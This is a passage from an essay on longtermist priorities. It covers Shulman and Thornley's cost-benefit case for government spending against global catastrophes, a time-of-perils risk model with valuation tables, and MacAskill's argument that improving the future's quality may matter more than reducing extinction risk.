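None of these objections applies to a case for preventing catastrophe that ignores future generations. Shulman and Thornley make such a case in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, with the method American agencies use to judge road safety and pollution rules. Officials work out how much people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death, and spend money on safety if the benefit at that price exceeds the cost.

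Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They rely mostly on Ord's figures to derive a 17% chance that AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war will cause one in the next hundred years. If the risk is the same in every decade, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

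They then consider a ten-year American programme to reduce the danger. It would include vaccine prototypes, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.

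Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays at once and the benefit arrives ten years later. Discounting at 7% a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion, of which $517 billion goes to Americans already alive. The programme therefore passes the test even without counting foreigners or future people. With a reduction of 0.5 points, which they consider more realistic, the benefits are more than five times the cost. If the discount rate and value of life are also less cautious, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

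The least well-supported number is the reduction in risk, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. A cut of 0.1 percentage points would remove about a twentieth of the danger they estimate for the decade. If the programme achieved only half of that, it would fail the test on their cautious assumptions. But the calculation doesn't depend on what happens to risk after the decade ends. Pessimism about the level of risk doesn't weaken the argument either, because a programme that removes a given fraction of the risk saves more people when the starting risk is higher.

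The same point changes the comparison with bednets. Greaves and MacAskill assumed only a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and guessed that $1 billion could prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. If that guess is combined with Ord's estimate of 10%, $100 would save about 0.8 present lives, more than thirty times as many as bednets. Spending to prevent AI catastrophes would then be an excellent way to help people now alive. If risk stayed at 20% forever, the same $100 would also save about four future lives, making the far future somewhat more important than the present, but not overwhelmingly so.

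Longtermism would still affect which precautions governments take. A refuge where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild would protect too few people to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments should also count what citizens are willing to pay out of moral concern for future generations. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. A refuge's value would depend on whether the Time of Perils Hypothesis is true, because most of that value would lie in the centuries after people rebuilt.

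Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should ask governments for no more than this. Voters would reject the sacrifices that strong longtermism could demand, while the cheapest and best precautions already pay for themselves. Further spending would reduce risk much less, partly because precautions overlap. For example, if laboratories rarely leaked pathogens, a system for detecting leaks would prevent less harm.

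### If the hypothesis is true

A longtermist who expects risk to fall could try to reduce this century's risk, make the fall come sooner or make it larger. If risk is 20% a century for five centuries and 0.1% a century afterwards, the time of perils model gives these values.

| Achievement | Effect | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cut this century's risk by 10% | Risk this century drops from 20% to 18% | 8v |
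| Shorten the perilous period by a century | Chance of reaching safety rises from 33% to 41% | 82v |
| Halve post-peril risk | Expected length of the safe period doubles to about 2,000 centuries | 328v |

The table doesn't show where a given effort would do most good, because the achievements it compares differ greatly in size. Removing a whole century of danger is ten times as much as removing a tenth of one. Bringing safety forward by just ten years is worth about 7v, a little less than the 10% cut in this century's risk. A 10% cut in post-peril risk is worth about 36v, over four times as much as the same percentage cut this century.

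People could end the perilous period sooner if they knew what would end it. Governments could install clean air systems in ten years instead of thirty, or researchers could find a reliable way to check an AI's goals before rivals need to sign a treaty. Faster economic growth might also shorten the period. But haste can make the remaining years more dangerous. If shortening the period from five centuries to four raised the risk from 20% to a little over 24% a century, the chance of reaching safety would be no better than before. If most of the danger came from a single transition, making it happen sooner would achieve little unless it also became safer.

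It is much harder to see how anyone alive today could halve the risk after the perilous period. The reduction would have to last as long as the safe period. If it lasted for only the first ten safe centuries, it would be worth about 1.6v, and if it lasted for a hundred, about 16v. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today, or their successors, will exist millions of years from now. He adds that each generation would have to persuade the next ones to make sacrifices, with no way to punish those that refused. If one generation ran a 10% risk, about 100,000 later generations would have to run none to bring the average down to one in a million.

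An AI institution that could preserve its goals is the most plausible exception, because its designers' choices might affect risk for as long as it lasted. A project with a 2.5% chance of halving post-peril risk would be worth as much as the 10% cut in this century's risk. Even a 2.5% estimate is hard to justify while nobody knows how to build such an institution. If safety came from wealth or wisdom, later generations would largely determine their own risk, and people today would do better to concentrate on helping humanity reach safety.

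### Whether a better future matters as much as a longer one

Reducing existential risk need not be the main longtermist project. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, separates the chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, which he calls Surviving, from the expected quality of the future if humanity does avoid it, which he calls Flourishing. He measures quality against the best future that humanity could realistically achieve. The expected value of the future is then roughly

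S × F,

where S is Surviving and F is Flourishing.

MacAskill's own estimates are close to 80% for S and 10% for F, which puts their product at about 8% of the best feasible value. Eliminating this century's risk of catastrophe would raise the product to 10%, a gain of two points. Making the future as good as possible, without changing the risk, would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would add as much value as eliminating the risk.

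The estimate for quality is low because MacAskill thinks that even a rich, peaceful world free of disease could fall far short of how good the future could be, for example by mistreating digital minds or wasting most of the resources in space. He suggests working to prevent small groups from using AI to seize power, deciding what values AI should have, and planning how to govern space. He also argues that few people work on these problems, whereas fear of death gives everyone some reason to care about extinction.

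In a supplement to *Better Futures*, MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell argue that the worlds people save from extinction may be worse than average. Suppose half of all possible worlds are well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best. The other half are badly run, with a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. Anyone who prevents a catastrophe is then 95% likely to be in a badly run world, so the future they save has an expected value of 1.9% of the best, compared with an average of 10% across all worlds. Later catastrophes are also more probable in badly run worlds, which strengthens Thorstad's worry about saving a future that won't last.

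MacAskill himself considers tractability, meaning how much a given effort can achieve, the weakest part of the case. The forum post *is increasing the value of futures tractable?* argues that societies are too complex for anyone to steer over centuries. It says that most attempts would do good in some plausible futures and harm in others, and that nobody knows which futures are more likely. It makes an exception for preventing extinction, because the effect on the number of future people is at least clear.

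The value of work on quality also depends on lasting survival. In the supplement, MacAskill and Trammell multiply S × F by the chance that humanity will survive the later centuries. They assume that nobody can change this chance, so it cancels out when they compare the two kinds of work. It still matters when comparing either with helping people today.

Suppose an action makes every century after this one 1% better. If risk stays at 20% per century and each century would otherwise be worth v, the action is worth about 0.03v. If risk drops to 0.01% per century after two centuries, it is worth about 64v. The 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.1v in the first case and 160v in the second. The fall in risk makes both actions far more valuable but barely changes their relative value.

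The improvement also has to last. If later generations undid it after ten centuries, it would be worth only about 0.06v even in the safer world. MacAskill's case therefore relies on lock-in, or on weaker ways that early choices shape later ones. In an essay for Forethought, he expects the variance in the value of the future to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that if distributions of power, values or institutions soon become permanent, modest improvements to them could be worth more than reducing existential risk.

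If an AI institution kept humanity safe and locked in its founders' values, those values would matter at least as much as the safety it provided. If risk fell because people grew rich or settled many worlds, humanity could be just as safe, but later generations could still change their values. The effects of most present attempts to improve the distant future would then fade, while preventing extinction would still have allowed those generations to exist.
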